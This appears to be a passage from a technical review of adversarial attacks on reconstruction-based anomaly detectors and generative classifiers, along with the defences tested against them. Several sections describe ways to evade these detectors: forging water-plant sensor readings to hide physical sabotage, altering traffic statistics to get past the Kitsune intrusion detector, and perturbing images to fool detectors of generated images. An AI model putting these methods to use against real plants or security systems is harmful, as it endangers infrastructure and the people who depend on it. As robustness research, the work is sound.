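When the attacker altered both normal images and anomalies, the detector gave the normal image a higher error than the anomaly in nearly every pair. Most of the damage came from altering the normal images. Altering anomalies to hide them barely affected detection on MNIST and moderately reduced it on FashionMNIST. This is probably because the attacker can lower an anomaly's error only as far as the network can rebuild something close to it, whereas a normal image's error has much more room to rise.

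An attacker trying to get an anomaly past a detector seldom controls other people's normal inputs, so the column for altered anomalies applies best to that attacker. The column for altered normal images applies to an attacker who wants to overwhelm the operator with false alarms.

The detector was close to chance on CIFAR-10 and ShanghaiTech before any attack, so the attacks had little detection ability to remove. Shrinking the video frames may have contributed to the weak result on ShanghaiTech, where the plain autoencoder of Gong and colleagues reached 0.697. On MVTec-AD, a fine scratch on a product may disappear at 32 by 32 pixels.

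Lo and colleagues also tried other attacks on MNIST, again altering both normal and anomalous images. A single gradient step lowered the AUROC to 0.350. An attack that changed only the one-pixel border, by up to 160 grey levels, lowered it to 0.014. In their examples, the network still captured the shapes of anomalous digits inside the altered border but could no longer rebuild the normal ones. Attacks computed on a substitute model were less effective, leaving the AUROC at 0.790.

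Six other detectors built on autoencoders, including a VAE, fell to between 0.056 and 0.295 under projected gradient descent on MNIST.

The attacker's objective mattered as much as the number of steps. An attack that changed only the encoder's code for each image left the AUROC at 0.773. A second attack compared the reconstruction with the original image, whereas the detector compares it with the altered image it receives. That attack gave an AUROC of 0.106, against 0.051 for an attack on the detector's own score. A detector can therefore look robust because the attack's objective differed slightly from the detector's score.

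### Restricting the code to principal components

Lo and colleagues propose a defence called PrincipaLS, which restricts the code to patterns learned from normal images. Their encoder turns an image into a grid of 16 positions, each with a vector of several hundred numbers. PrincipaLS compresses this code in two steps:

1. It replaces the vector at each position $p$ with $\mu + a_p u$, where the mean vector $\mu$ and the direction $u$ are the same everywhere. Only the 16 multipliers $a_p$ now depend on the image.
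2. It replaces the map of multipliers $a$ with $\nu + \sum_{k=1}^{8} b_k w_k$, where $\nu$ is a learned mean map and the $w_k$ are eight learned maps. Only the eight weights $b_k$ now depend on the image.

The decoder receives a full-size code rebuilt from those eight weights. The network updates the means, direction and maps only during training, so an attacker can influence the code only through the weights. After training on 2s, the network tends to rebuild any digit as a 2, so other digits have a large error even when an attacker has altered them.

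Lo and colleagues combine this with adversarial training on normal images whose error the attack has raised. The table shows how much detection each defence recovered when the attacker altered both kinds of image:

| Dataset | AUROC, no defence | AUROC, adversarial training | AUROC, PrincipaLS | AUROC, PrincipaLS without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.706 | 0.973 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.613 | 0.909 |
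| CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.246 | 0.577 |
| MVTec-AD | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.243 | 0.638 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.034 | 0.168 | 0.223 | 0.498 |

PrincipaLS recovered useful detection on the first two datasets but still did worse than chance on the other three. It also slightly improved detection of unaltered images on MNIST and FashionMNIST, whereas defences for classifiers often worsen performance on unaltered images.

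PrincipaLS did much less against an attacker who only hides anomalies. On MNIST, it lowered the AUROC under that attack from 0.939 to 0.881. On FashionMNIST, the AUROC was almost the same with the defence (0.781) as without it (0.788). The defence helped only on CIFAR-10, where it raised the AUROC from 0.332 to 0.407. Adversarial training alone lowered the MNIST AUROC to 0.753. Lo and colleagues attribute the losses to training on altered normal images only, since a novelty detector has no anomalies to train on. The network learns to rebuild altered images well, and this evidently carries over in part to altered anomalies.

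Part of the benefit may come from a narrower code. If the number of channels doubles at every layer, as the description of the encoder suggests, the undefended code holds 8,192 numbers, eight times the number of pixels in a greyscale image of this size. Allowing 64 directions in the first step instead of one lowered the AUROC under attack from 0.706 to 0.557. The main comparisons don't include an ordinary autoencoder with an eight-number code, which would separate the effect of the principal components from that of the bottleneck.

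Lo and colleagues designed two more attacks specifically against the defence. One searched for inputs that the compression would leave unchanged, and the other pushed the compressed code away from its original value. Neither lowered the AUROC more than the original attack had. This is limited support for the defence, because the added goals competed with the original one. The original attack also already used gradients through the compression, which is differentiable.

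### Searching for the best reconstruction

Another defence deals with encoders that react abruptly to small changes in the input. Suppose a network can output only −1 or +1 and should pick whichever is nearer to the input, but its encoder switches between them at 0.5 instead of 0. It rebuilds 0.49 as −1, an error of 1.49, and 0.51 as +1, an error of 0.49, so changing the input by 0.02 cuts the error by about two-thirds.

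This can't happen if the network always returns the possible output closest to its input. If an attacker moves the input by some distance, the output closest to the altered input is at most that much further from the original, so the distance to the closest output can fall by no more than the length of the change.

In *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020) build this idea into their Approximate Projection Autoencoder (APAE), which adjusts the code of each input to improve the reconstruction before measuring the error. They developed it for readings from an industrial testbed. The anomalies come from physical attacks on the plant, and the attacker disguises them with small changes to the data.

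The guarantee has limits. An attack that can change every pixel value by 25 grey levels can lower the root-mean-square error by 25 grey levels. A better reconstruction also lowers the error of unaltered anomalies, which makes them harder to detect. In the example above, the search would rebuild 0.49 as +1, so its distance would be 0.51 even before an attack. The guarantee holds only if the search finds the closest output, which gradient descent on the code may not do.

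APAE recovered little performance on images. When Lo and colleagues altered both kinds of image, it raised the AUROC from 0.051 to 0.104 on MNIST and from 0.034 to 0.097 on CIFAR-10. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that APAE's inner search is hard to differentiate through, and therefore includes in its tests an attack that approximates the gradient, as other researchers had done against PixelDefend's repair step. On MVTec-AD, the paper's diffusion-based detector largely outperformed both APAE and PrincipaLS.

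### MagNet and the attack that passed it

*MagNet* (2017) describes a defence for image classifiers that uses autoencoders trained on clean images. The defence rejects images that lie far from the clean data, using reconstruction error as a measure of distance. It replaces the remaining images with their reconstructions, in the hope of removing whatever would mislead the classifier.

The original test of MagNet counted an attack as blocked if MagNet rejected the image or the classifier labelled it correctly. By this measure, MagNet blocked more than 99% of images from a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner, at every strength tested. But the attack wasn't designed to evade MagNet, and the measure doesn't show how much of the success came from reconstruction error.

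Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, then adapted their attack and defeated MagNet with only slightly more distortion. According to *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner knew that the defence relied on autoencoders but did not use its exact parameters. The 2018 paper also reports that MagNet fails against some images made without any knowledge of the defence. The attack that produced them limits the total change across all pixels, which favours changing few of them.

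Smaller changes are also harder to detect. *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that MagNet caught every image from a one-step gradient attack at $\epsilon = 32$ but only 3% at $\epsilon = 16$. A fixed threshold on reconstruction error could explain such a steep drop. If an autoencoder removes a change of $\epsilon$ grey levels per pixel and rebuilds the rest of the image as usual, the mean squared error rises by about $\epsilon^2$, which is 1,024 at $\epsilon = 32$ and 256 at $\epsilon = 16$. A threshold 600 above the normal average would catch most of the stronger attacks and miss most of the weaker ones.

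Liu and colleagues therefore add a second measurement, the difference between the classifier's predictions for an image and for its reconstruction. A small malicious change may hardly affect the reconstruction error, but the classifier's label can change when the autoencoder removes it. An attacker who knows about both measurements would need an image that the autoencoder rebuilds well and that keeps its wrong label after reconstruction.

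As with PixelDefend, these attacks begin with normal images, so they don't test whether reconstruction error catches real outliers.

### Forged readings from water systems

Industrial plants are a more natural test of hidden anomalies, because a saboteur has a reason to make the readings look normal. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who manipulates a water system and forges some of the sensor readings sent to the detector.

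The experiments used two datasets. BATADAL is a simulated water network with 43 sensor and actuator readings, recorded every 15 minutes. WADI is a real testbed in Singapore, and the experiments used readings taken every second from 82 of its sensors. The detector is an autoencoder trained on normal operation. It raises an alarm when the average squared error over a short window exceeds the 99.5th percentile of the training errors.

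The researchers compared three kinds of forgery. In a replay attack, the attacker sends readings recorded during normal operation. A white-box attacker can compute the detector's error and searches for readings that lower it. A black-box attacker knows only that the detector relies on deep learning, and uses a separate autoencoder, trained on intercepted normal data, to make anomalous readings look normal.

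The table gives recall, the share of time steps during physical attacks that the detector flagged. The false-positive rate was about 1% on both datasets.

| Sensors under the attacker's control | Forgery | Recall, BATADAL | Recall, WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Those of one controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
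| Those of one controller | White-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Those of one controller | Black-box | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The attacker in the last three rows could still read every sensor. When the black-box attacker could read only the sensors of the compromised controller, recall was 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI.

Replaying recorded sensor readings was the best forgery when the attacker controlled every sensor, but often the worst when the attacker controlled only some of them. On BATADAL, replaying a chosen subset of the 43 sensors usually raised more alarms than forging nothing, until the subset reached 40. The autoencoder has learned how tank levels and pump flows normally go together, so a recorded tank level that is normal by itself can still raise the reconstruction error if it doesn't match the flow through the pumps at that moment.

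The other two forgeries account for these relationships. By changing only 4 of WADI's 82 sensors, an attacker could cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12. Controlling more sensors did not always help the black-box attacker, who did slightly better on WADI with three well-chosen sensors than with all 82.

Using only 5% of the normal recordings, the black-box attack still reduced recall to 0.22 on BATADAL and 0.24 on WADI. It also worked against both a recurrent and a convolutional detector, so changing the architecture would not be much of a defence.

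Recall is measured over time steps rather than incidents, so a detector that flags 12% of the steps in a long attack may still alert the operator at some point. Erba and colleagues' live trial on the WADI testbed is more informative about whether whole attacks escape detection. They repeated five physical manipulations that lasted between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector flagged four of them without forgery, and none when the researchers used either the white-box or the black-box method. Both methods had control of all the sensors, so the trial does not show whether a more limited attacker would also have escaped every alarm.

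### Altered statistics of network traffic

In *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested Kitsune, an intrusion detector light enough to run on network switches. Kitsune summarises each packet and the recent state of its channel in more than 100 statistics, which it divides into groups. A small autoencoder reconstructs each group, and a final autoencoder takes the reconstruction errors as input. The final autoencoder's own reconstruction error is the novelty score. Kitsune learns from live traffic and treats all training traffic as legitimate.

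The researchers used traffic that included Mirai, malicious software that takes over household devices. They compared four standard attack algorithms. Some limit the number of statistics that change, and others limit the size of the changes. The researchers considered both malicious traffic that passes as normal and normal traffic that triggers alarms. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) classifies this as a white-box attack.

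In the case that required the fewest changes, altering an average of 1.38 statistics was enough for malicious inputs to deceive the detector. This average does not measure how far each statistic had to move. An attacker could stay within a limit on the number of changes by giving a single statistic an extreme value.

The attack also altered Kitsune's normalized statistics directly, without producing any packets. Clements and colleagues consider it feasible to craft traffic with the required statistics, but their experiment did not test this. Several statistics may describe the same channel, so a packet that changes one is likely to change others. The traffic would also have to remain harmful. The result therefore shows a weakness in the autoencoders, but not how easily an intruder could exploit it.

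### Constraints outside image datasets

Image studies use $\epsilon$ to limit how much an attacker may change an anomaly, so that it remains an anomaly. Attacks on a water system need no such limit, because the anomaly is in the pumps and tanks and stays there whatever the sensors report. Erba and colleagues therefore let the attacker replace a reading with any value from its normal range. If the attacker consistently replays normal readings for every sensor, the detector receives truly normal data, and no other detector that saw only those readings could do better. Tests in which the attacker controls only some sensors are more informative about reconstruction error, because they leave a contradiction between forged and unaltered readings that the detector could find.

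Restricting which values an attacker can change is not enough to protect a detector. The border attack on MNIST could alter only 124 of 1,024 pixels, yet it did more damage than changing all of them slightly. The restriction matters more in a plant, because physical laws relate the sensor readings to one another, whereas an image attacker can choose every pixel value independently. Some plant readings are also discrete, such as whether a pump is on or off, and a pump's speed must read zero when it is off.

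The attacker also has limited time and feedback. Each reading must be forged in time to replace the real one, without knowing the next. The black-box method took about 5 milliseconds per step on WADI. The white-box search averaged 0.6 seconds but varied widely, so some steps probably took longer than the one-second interval between readings. The attacker also can't try many candidates on the real detector, because a failed attempt might raise the alarm. The white-box attacker avoids this risk by testing on a copy of the detector, and the black-box attacker by never querying it.

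Erba and colleagues say that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually stop forgery between the plant and the detector, but would add costs to normal operation. An intruder on the computer that runs the detector could still change the readings after they arrive.

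## Generative classifiers tested on ambiguous and attacked inputs

A generative classifier uses the same class densities to label an input and to decide whether to reject it. To get a wrong label accepted, an attacker must make the wrong class the most probable while keeping the density within its normal range. Early tests suggested this was hard, but they used handwritten digits or only two kinds of photograph.

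### One autoencoder per digit

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduces Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), a classifier with a separate VAE trained on each of the ten digits. ABS picks the digit whose VAE gives the image the highest likelihood bound. An attacker could fool a VAE's encoder, so ABS uses the encoder only in training. At test time it tries 8,000 random codes for each class and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.

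The score $\ell_c(x)$ of class $c$ then depends mainly on the distance between the image and the closest image that the class's decoder can produce. If the correct decoder's closest output is at distance $a$ and every other decoder's is at least $b$ away, no change shorter than $(b-a)/2$ can alter the label, ignoring a small term for improbable codes. With distances of 2 and 5, the label is safe against any change shorter than 1.5. In the full version of this argument, the label was guaranteed against changes up to a length that averaged 0.69, where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. The guarantee assumes that the search always finds the closest output.

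ABS also builds a density test into its confidence:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \big(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta\big)}.$$

If an image is very improbable under every class, the constant $\eta$ dominates and each digit gets a probability near 10%. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and searched for images that a classifier would label as a given digit with at least 90% confidence. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one labelled unrecognisable images with that much confidence, but ABS did not.

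The next table gives accuracy under the most effective of many attacks on each image, for three limits on how much an attack could alter the image. All five classifiers labelled about 99% of unaltered images correctly.

| Classifier | Total length up to 1.5 | Each pixel up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Adversarially trained network | 35% | 88% | 0% |
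| ABS | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| ABS, rounded pixels | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS had little defence against changes of 0.3 to every pixel, which can add up to a Euclidean distance of 8.4. Rounding each pixel to black or white restored most of its accuracy, but helped the ordinary network nearly as much. Almost all MNIST pixels are already black or white, so rounding removes many small changes, whatever the classifier.

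Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the search for codes prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients, which may have made ABS look stronger than it is. They estimated gradients numerically and designed an attack that moves the image towards its best reconstruction under a wrong class. A preliminary version of ABS for CIFAR-10 reached only 54% accuracy on unaltered images.

### Three rejection rules

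Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built classifiers from VAEs that model images and labels together, and compared three ways of rejecting an input:

- The marginal rule is the usual threshold on $\log p(x)$.
- The joint rule rejects $x$ if $-\log p(x, y)$ exceeds a threshold for the predicted class $y$.
- The divergence rule rejects $x$ if its class probabilities differ too much from the average for training images of the predicted class.

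The joint rule is meant to catch an image that looks normal but has the wrong label. A photograph of a cat may have a normal density overall, but its density under the label "dog" should be low. The divergence rule flags unusual levels of confidence and works with any classifier, generative or not.

The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of clean training images. They used MNIST and two classes from CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and frogs. They limited CIFAR-10 to two classes because two of their models labelled fewer than half of the images in the full dataset correctly. Even with two classes, the generative models were 89% to 92% accurate, compared with 97% for a discriminative network.

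The generative classifiers generally withstood attacks better than discriminative ones. When projected gradient descent could change each pixel value by up to $\epsilon = 0.05$ (about 13 grey levels), they labelled 67% to 84% of the aeroplanes and frogs correctly. On MNIST, the marginal and joint rules detected successful attacks once $\epsilon$ reached 0.3. On the photographs, both rules missed attacks at $\epsilon = 0.1$, even though these attacks often succeeded and visibly changed the image.

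These attackers did not know about the detector, so Li and colleagues also tested an attack designed to produce both a wrong label and a normal joint density. The table shows its results on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.2$ for GBZ, the model that had generally done best. The last column multiplies the share of mislabelled images by the share of those that escaped detection.

| Weight on evading the detector | Images labelled correctly | Successful attacks detected | Images mislabelled and undetected |
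|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the attack cannot defeat the classifier and the detector together, because doing better against one meant doing worse against the other. But at a weight of 1, it defeated both on more than a fifth of the images. An attacker could also try several weights on each image and keep whichever worked.

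The photographs were much easier to attack. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, GBZ labelled about 60% of the attacked images correctly, and the joint rule detected about 6% of the successful attacks. For GBY, a related model in which each class has its own distribution of codes, the figures were about 30% and 1%. The attack therefore caused undetected errors on more than a third of images for GBZ and more than two-thirds for GBY.

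Stronger attacks on this defence may exist. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes it as particularly hard to evaluate because it is so complex, and recommends simple attacks that precisely target its most important parts.

### Why the label hardly affects the likelihood

Fetaya and colleagues, whose concentric-sphere example rules out a general guarantee of robustness, also trained and tested a version of Glow in which each class has its own Gaussian in the latent space. When they trained it on CIFAR-10 for likelihood alone, it reached only 56.8% accuracy. Adding a classification objective raised this to between 83% and 84%, but worsened the likelihood from 3.47 to about 3.53 bits per dimension.

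The training objective explains the low accuracy. The cost of an image and its label splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(x, y) = -\log p(x) - \log p(y \mid x).$$

A model that ignores the label and gives every class a probability of 10% has a loss of $\log 10 = 2.3$ nats on the second part. The first part is about 7,500 nats for a CIFAR-10 image. Learning the classes perfectly would therefore improve the score by only about 0.001 bits per dimension.

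Confident mistakes lower the log-likelihood by more than this. If a model always gives its chosen class a probability of 99.999% and divides the rest equally among the other nine, each mistake lowers the log-likelihood by 13.7 nats. Such a model has a worse likelihood than one that ignores the label if it is wrong more than about 17% of the time.

A conditional PixelCNN++ showed the same conflict. When trained for likelihood alone, it had an accuracy of 25.5% at 3.05 bits per dimension. A heavily weighted classification objective raised its accuracy to 85.8% but worsened its likelihood to 3.34 bits per dimension.

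The same arithmetic weakens the joint rule. With ten classes, a label is 99.999% certain if the log-density under its class exceeds that under every other class by about 14 nats. (Fetaya and colleagues give about 6, the value in base-10 logarithms.) Their detector rejected CIFAR-10 images above 4.0 bits per dimension. An average image, at 3.53, was about 1,000 nats below that limit, so pairing it with the wrong label would lower its log-density by only a small fraction of that gap. Histograms of the test images' likelihoods under the correct class and the most probable wrong class confirmed that the label made little difference.

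### Images between two classes

To see whether the model left a region of low density between classes, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_0.$$

They tried 100 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each pair. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the result shows both images at once, such as a truck overlaid on a frog, and a good detector should reject it.

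On MNIST, all blends of a pair passed the detector for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, they all passed for 100% of 1,179 pairs, and the model assigned blends a slightly higher likelihood on average than the real photographs. The CIFAR-10 threshold was not lenient, since it accepted only 78.6% of real test images. The researchers chose original images that passed the threshold, which makes their blends more likely to pass, but they did the same for MNIST.

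Contrast probably accounts for part of the difference. An equal blend of two unrelated photographs has about half the pixel variance of the originals, which tends to raise its likelihood. The blend also lays the detail of one photograph over the smooth areas of the other, which should have the opposite effect. On MNIST, blending turns white strokes grey, and the training images contain few grey pixels.

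### Why one adaptive attack succeeds and another fails

Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the classifiers in two ways. The Carlini–Wagner attack starts from the original image and follows gradients, aiming to keep the total change small. The boundary attack uses no gradients. It starts from an image that already produces the result the attacker wants and moves it towards the original, keeping only steps that preserve that result.

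They made both attacks adaptive. They added a penalty to the Carlini–Wagner attack for exceeding the detector's threshold. For the boundary attack, they treated rejection as an additional class called "non-image". The detector rejected all random starting images, so the boundary attack started from a real image of the target class.

The table gives the share of images for which an attack produced a wrong label without being detected. The ranges cover two versions of the model.

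| Attack | Target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | Classifier only | 0–1% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Classifier and detector | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Boundary | Classifier only | 36–43% | 67–72% |
| Boundary | Classifier and detector | 0% | 100% |

The attack could change an image by an L2 distance of at most 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255 on CIFAR-10. Spreading the CIFAR-10 limit evenly over an image would change each value by only about 0.6 grey levels.

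The interpolation results explain why the boundary attack succeeds on CIFAR-10. A path of accepted images connects the starting photograph to the original, so the search can move nearly all the way to the original without triggering the detector. On MNIST, a region of rejected images blocks the search.

The Carlini–Wagner attack starts from the original image and tries to get it misclassified without triggering the detector. These aims compete because, as Pope and colleagues found, tiny changes can sharply lower an image's likelihood under Glow. A change that produces the wrong label can therefore easily push the image over the detector's threshold, and gradient descent has to find a rare change that satisfies both aims. The boundary attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image tested, so such changes existed, and the Carlini–Wagner attack failed because its search did not find them.

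The 0% on MNIST does not prove robustness either. A boundary attack that ignored the detector caused more than a third of the digits to be misclassified without being detected, because it could pass through the rejected region and sometimes ended up beyond it. Fetaya and colleagues nevertheless regard ABS as evidence that generative classifiers can be very robust in practice, at least on MNIST. They also note that Li and colleagues did not try the boundary attack on their two-class photographs.

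### Digits on photographic backgrounds

CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST both to classify and to model. To separate these two difficulties, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The digits stayed as easy to recognise, but the model also had to predict a background photograph that revealed nothing about the label. Blurring the backgrounds made them easier to predict.

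| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on strongly blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the model classified digits almost as well as on MNIST, but it again assigned blends of two images at least as high a likelihood as the originals. Poor classification therefore can't explain the failure on CIFAR-10. Fetaya and colleagues attribute it to variation unrelated to the class, such as a cat's position or the scene behind it. Knowing the digit in an MNIST image is enough to guess most pixels fairly accurately, whereas knowing that a photograph shows a cat leaves most of them uncertain.

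The result fits this explanation, but the photographic backgrounds also introduced the contrast effect of blending, which favours double exposures regardless of class. The comparison is about blends, so it does not directly measure whether the new backgrounds make the classifier easier to attack.

### A flow classifier for ImageNet

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, scaled a flow classifier to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The classifier has one Gaussian per class in its latent space, like the model of Fetaya and colleagues. A setting $\beta$ controls the balance between modelling the images and separating the classes.

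They used a typicality test to detect photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and snow.

| $\beta$ | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Mean AUROC, damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no classification) | – | 2.59 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 0.736 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 0.659 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 0.558 |
| Classification only | 76.3% | 47.01 | 0.442 |

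The published mean for $\beta = 1$ is 0.679, but the 15 results behind it average 0.756, which is the figure used here. With that correction, detection gets steadily worse as the weight on classification increases. ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network of similar design, reached 77.4%.

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of damage. At $\beta = 1$, the AUROC was above 0.95 for three kinds of noise and for lowered contrast, but only 0.330 for snow and 0.435 for altered brightness. The damaged photographs still showed subjects from the model's 1,000 classes, so the test does not measure whether the model would reject an object outside those classes. The generative classifiers were also no more accurate than ResNet-50 at labeling damaged images.

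Mackowiak and colleagues also measured how far apart two pixels could be and still affect the same internal feature. In images 224 pixels wide, models with low $\beta$ relied mostly on windows about 64 pixels wide, almost as narrow as the architecture allowed. This suggests that local detail matters most for estimating likelihood.

The Carlini–Wagner attack made every model misclassify all 200 test images, but the changes needed were about twice as large for the generative classifiers as for ResNet-50. The models with $\beta$ of 1 and 2 also assigned complete confidence to their wrong labels, so the usual reject option for ambiguous inputs would not have helped.

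In a further test, the attacker tried to bring the image's log-likelihood to the median of the training images:

$$\big(\mathrm{median}(\log p(x_{\text{train}})) - \log p(x_{\text{attack}})\big)^2.$$

This required even larger changes. The model with $\beta = 1$ still detected attacks reasonably well in some settings, but detectors that were already weak fell well below chance. The attacked images had uniformly lower contrast. Mackowiak and colleagues suggest that the lower contrast raised the likelihood enough to offset the drop caused by the noise-like pattern that changed the label.

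### Classifiers over learned features

A generative classifier can also model the features that a discriminative network extracts from an image. Li and colleagues did this for all ten CIFAR-10 classes with VGG16, a pretrained image classifier. Accuracy was between 88% and 94%, compared with below 50% for two of their pixel-based models. The feature-based classifiers also resisted and detected attacks better than VGG16 alone. Features from a middle layer worked better than those from near the output.

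Wang (2020), in *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier*, took this further by modelling only a trained network's scores for the ten classes. The method leaves the network unchanged and maps its scores to a new representation with one Gaussian per class. It rejects an image whose log-density under the predicted class falls below the first percentile for correctly labelled training images.

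With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the method rejected 98.4% of SVHN house numbers using one base network and 98.5% using another, while rejecting about 4% of CIFAR-10 test images. It probably improves on pixel likelihood because it discards most of the variation unrelated to class, so the class accounts for much more of the density. However, this result covers only one set of outliers.

Damaged CIFAR-10 images were harder to handle. With the better of the two networks, rejecting 49% of the images raised average accuracy from 72% to 93%. At the most severe level of damage, the method rejected 68% and still mislabelled 15% of those it accepted.

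Wang also found that the method rejected more attacked images as $\epsilon$ grew from 4 to 8 grey levels, but used a standard attack that was not designed to evade the rejection rule. An adaptive attacker would look for an image whose ten class scores resemble those of a normal image from the wrong class. The detector could not detect anything else wrong with that image, because its only input is the ten scores.

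Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, kept the image as the input but gave up training for likelihood. For each class $k$, a network $D_k$ learns to give high values to images of that class and low values to images of the other nine, even after an attacker has altered them. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_k}[\log D_k(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{other}}}\Big[\min_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon}\log\big(1 - D_k(x')\big)\Big].$$

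Yin interprets the network's output, before the final step maps it to between 0 and 1, as an unnormalized log-density for the class. Separating the classes is now the whole task, whereas under maximum likelihood it accounted for about 2 nats in 7,500.

On CIFAR-10, this classifier labelled 88.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 90.8% for an adversarially trained discriminative network. Under attacks limited to changes with a total length of 0.5, the generative classifier scored 72.3% and the discriminative network 70.2%, and the generative classifier's lead grew with larger changes. The attack was designed for this type of classifier. It raises the score of each wrong class in turn and keeps the most successful result. Yin used the test set to choose when to stop training, which may have slightly inflated the accuracy.

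The other nine classes were the only outliers in training, and the comparison measures how often the classifier picks the right label. It does not show whether all ten scores would be low for an image of a house number.

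## Attacks on diffusion scores and diffusion classifiers

Most diffusion scores depend on random noise, and some take many denoising steps to compute. Both can spoil the gradients an attacker relies on, so an attack may fail because of poor gradients even when the detector is not robust.

### Noisy and incomplete gradients

Each evaluation of a denoising error draws new noise, so the gradient varies between evaluations. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel value is a tenth of the standard deviation of this variation. The gradient from a single draw then has the right sign 54% of the time. Projected gradient descent uses only the sign, so on average a step makes 8% of the progress it would make with the true gradient. Averaging the gradient over 100 draws gives the right sign 84% of the time and 68% of the progress. Researchers call this averaging expectation over transformation (EOT).

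Backpropagating through a long denoising chain takes a lot of memory, because the standard method stores the network's internal values for every step. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of these values and recomputes the rest, which is slower but gives the exact gradient. The adjoint method solves a second equation in reverse, and its memory use does not grow with the length of the chain, but numerical errors can distort the result. An attacker can also run the chain forwards as usual but compute the gradient as if the chain returned its input unchanged. This is a form of BPDA, the approximation that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used against PixelDefend.

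The measured robustness of DiffPure, a defence from 2022, depends heavily on how the attack is run. DiffPure adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its designers attacked it with gradients computed by the adjoint method and reported that it still labelled 71.29% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at $\epsilon = 8$ grey levels. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, lowered this to 44.53% with exact gradients, 200 attack steps and 10 gradients averaged at each step. Even that figure may be too high, because by their own measure DiffPure's gradients are so random that the attack would have to average about 640 per step to make them as consistent as an ordinary diffusion classifier's.

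A sound test therefore backpropagates through the detector's whole calculation. It averages over enough random draws and takes enough attack steps that adding more of either no longer changes the result. It also scores the final image with fresh noise, since an attack might succeed only for the noise it was tuned on.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors that use reconstruction error to tell photographs from generated images. Image generators tend to reconstruct generated images more accurately than photographs, so a low error suggests that an image is generated. The task is related to novelty detection, with generated images as the familiar data and photographs as the outliers. But two of the three methods they tested train a classifier on labelled examples of both, whereas a novelty detector normally has no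 outliers to train on.

- DIRE carries an image to noise and back along the probability-flow path, then gives the map of pixel errors to a trained classifier.
- LaRE² compresses the image, adds noise and measures how well the network predicts that noise. Its trained classifier receives the image as well as the error map.
- AEROBLADE skips the diffusion process. It passes the image through the generator's VAE and applies a threshold to the LPIPS distance between the original and the reconstruction.

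The researchers combined each method with four image generators to make 12 detectors, and tested each on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 5,000 generated images. DIRE was almost always right on unaltered images from the generator it had been trained on. Projected gradient descent, run for 100 steps at $\epsilon = 8$, reduced the accuracy of all 12 detectors to nearly 0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The detectors now labelled almost every photograph as generated and almost every generated image as real.

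The AEROBLADE result is the most relevant to novelty detection because the attacker must push a photograph's reconstruction error below a threshold to pass it off as generated, just as they would to hide an outlier from an autoencoder. The attack did this for nearly every photograph. At $\epsilon = 1$, AEROBLADE still classified about 20% of images correctly after 100 steps. LaRE² stayed accurate under short attacks at small $\epsilon$ for two of the generators, but its accuracy fell to nearly 0% as the attack continued, so a test with few steps would have made it look robust.

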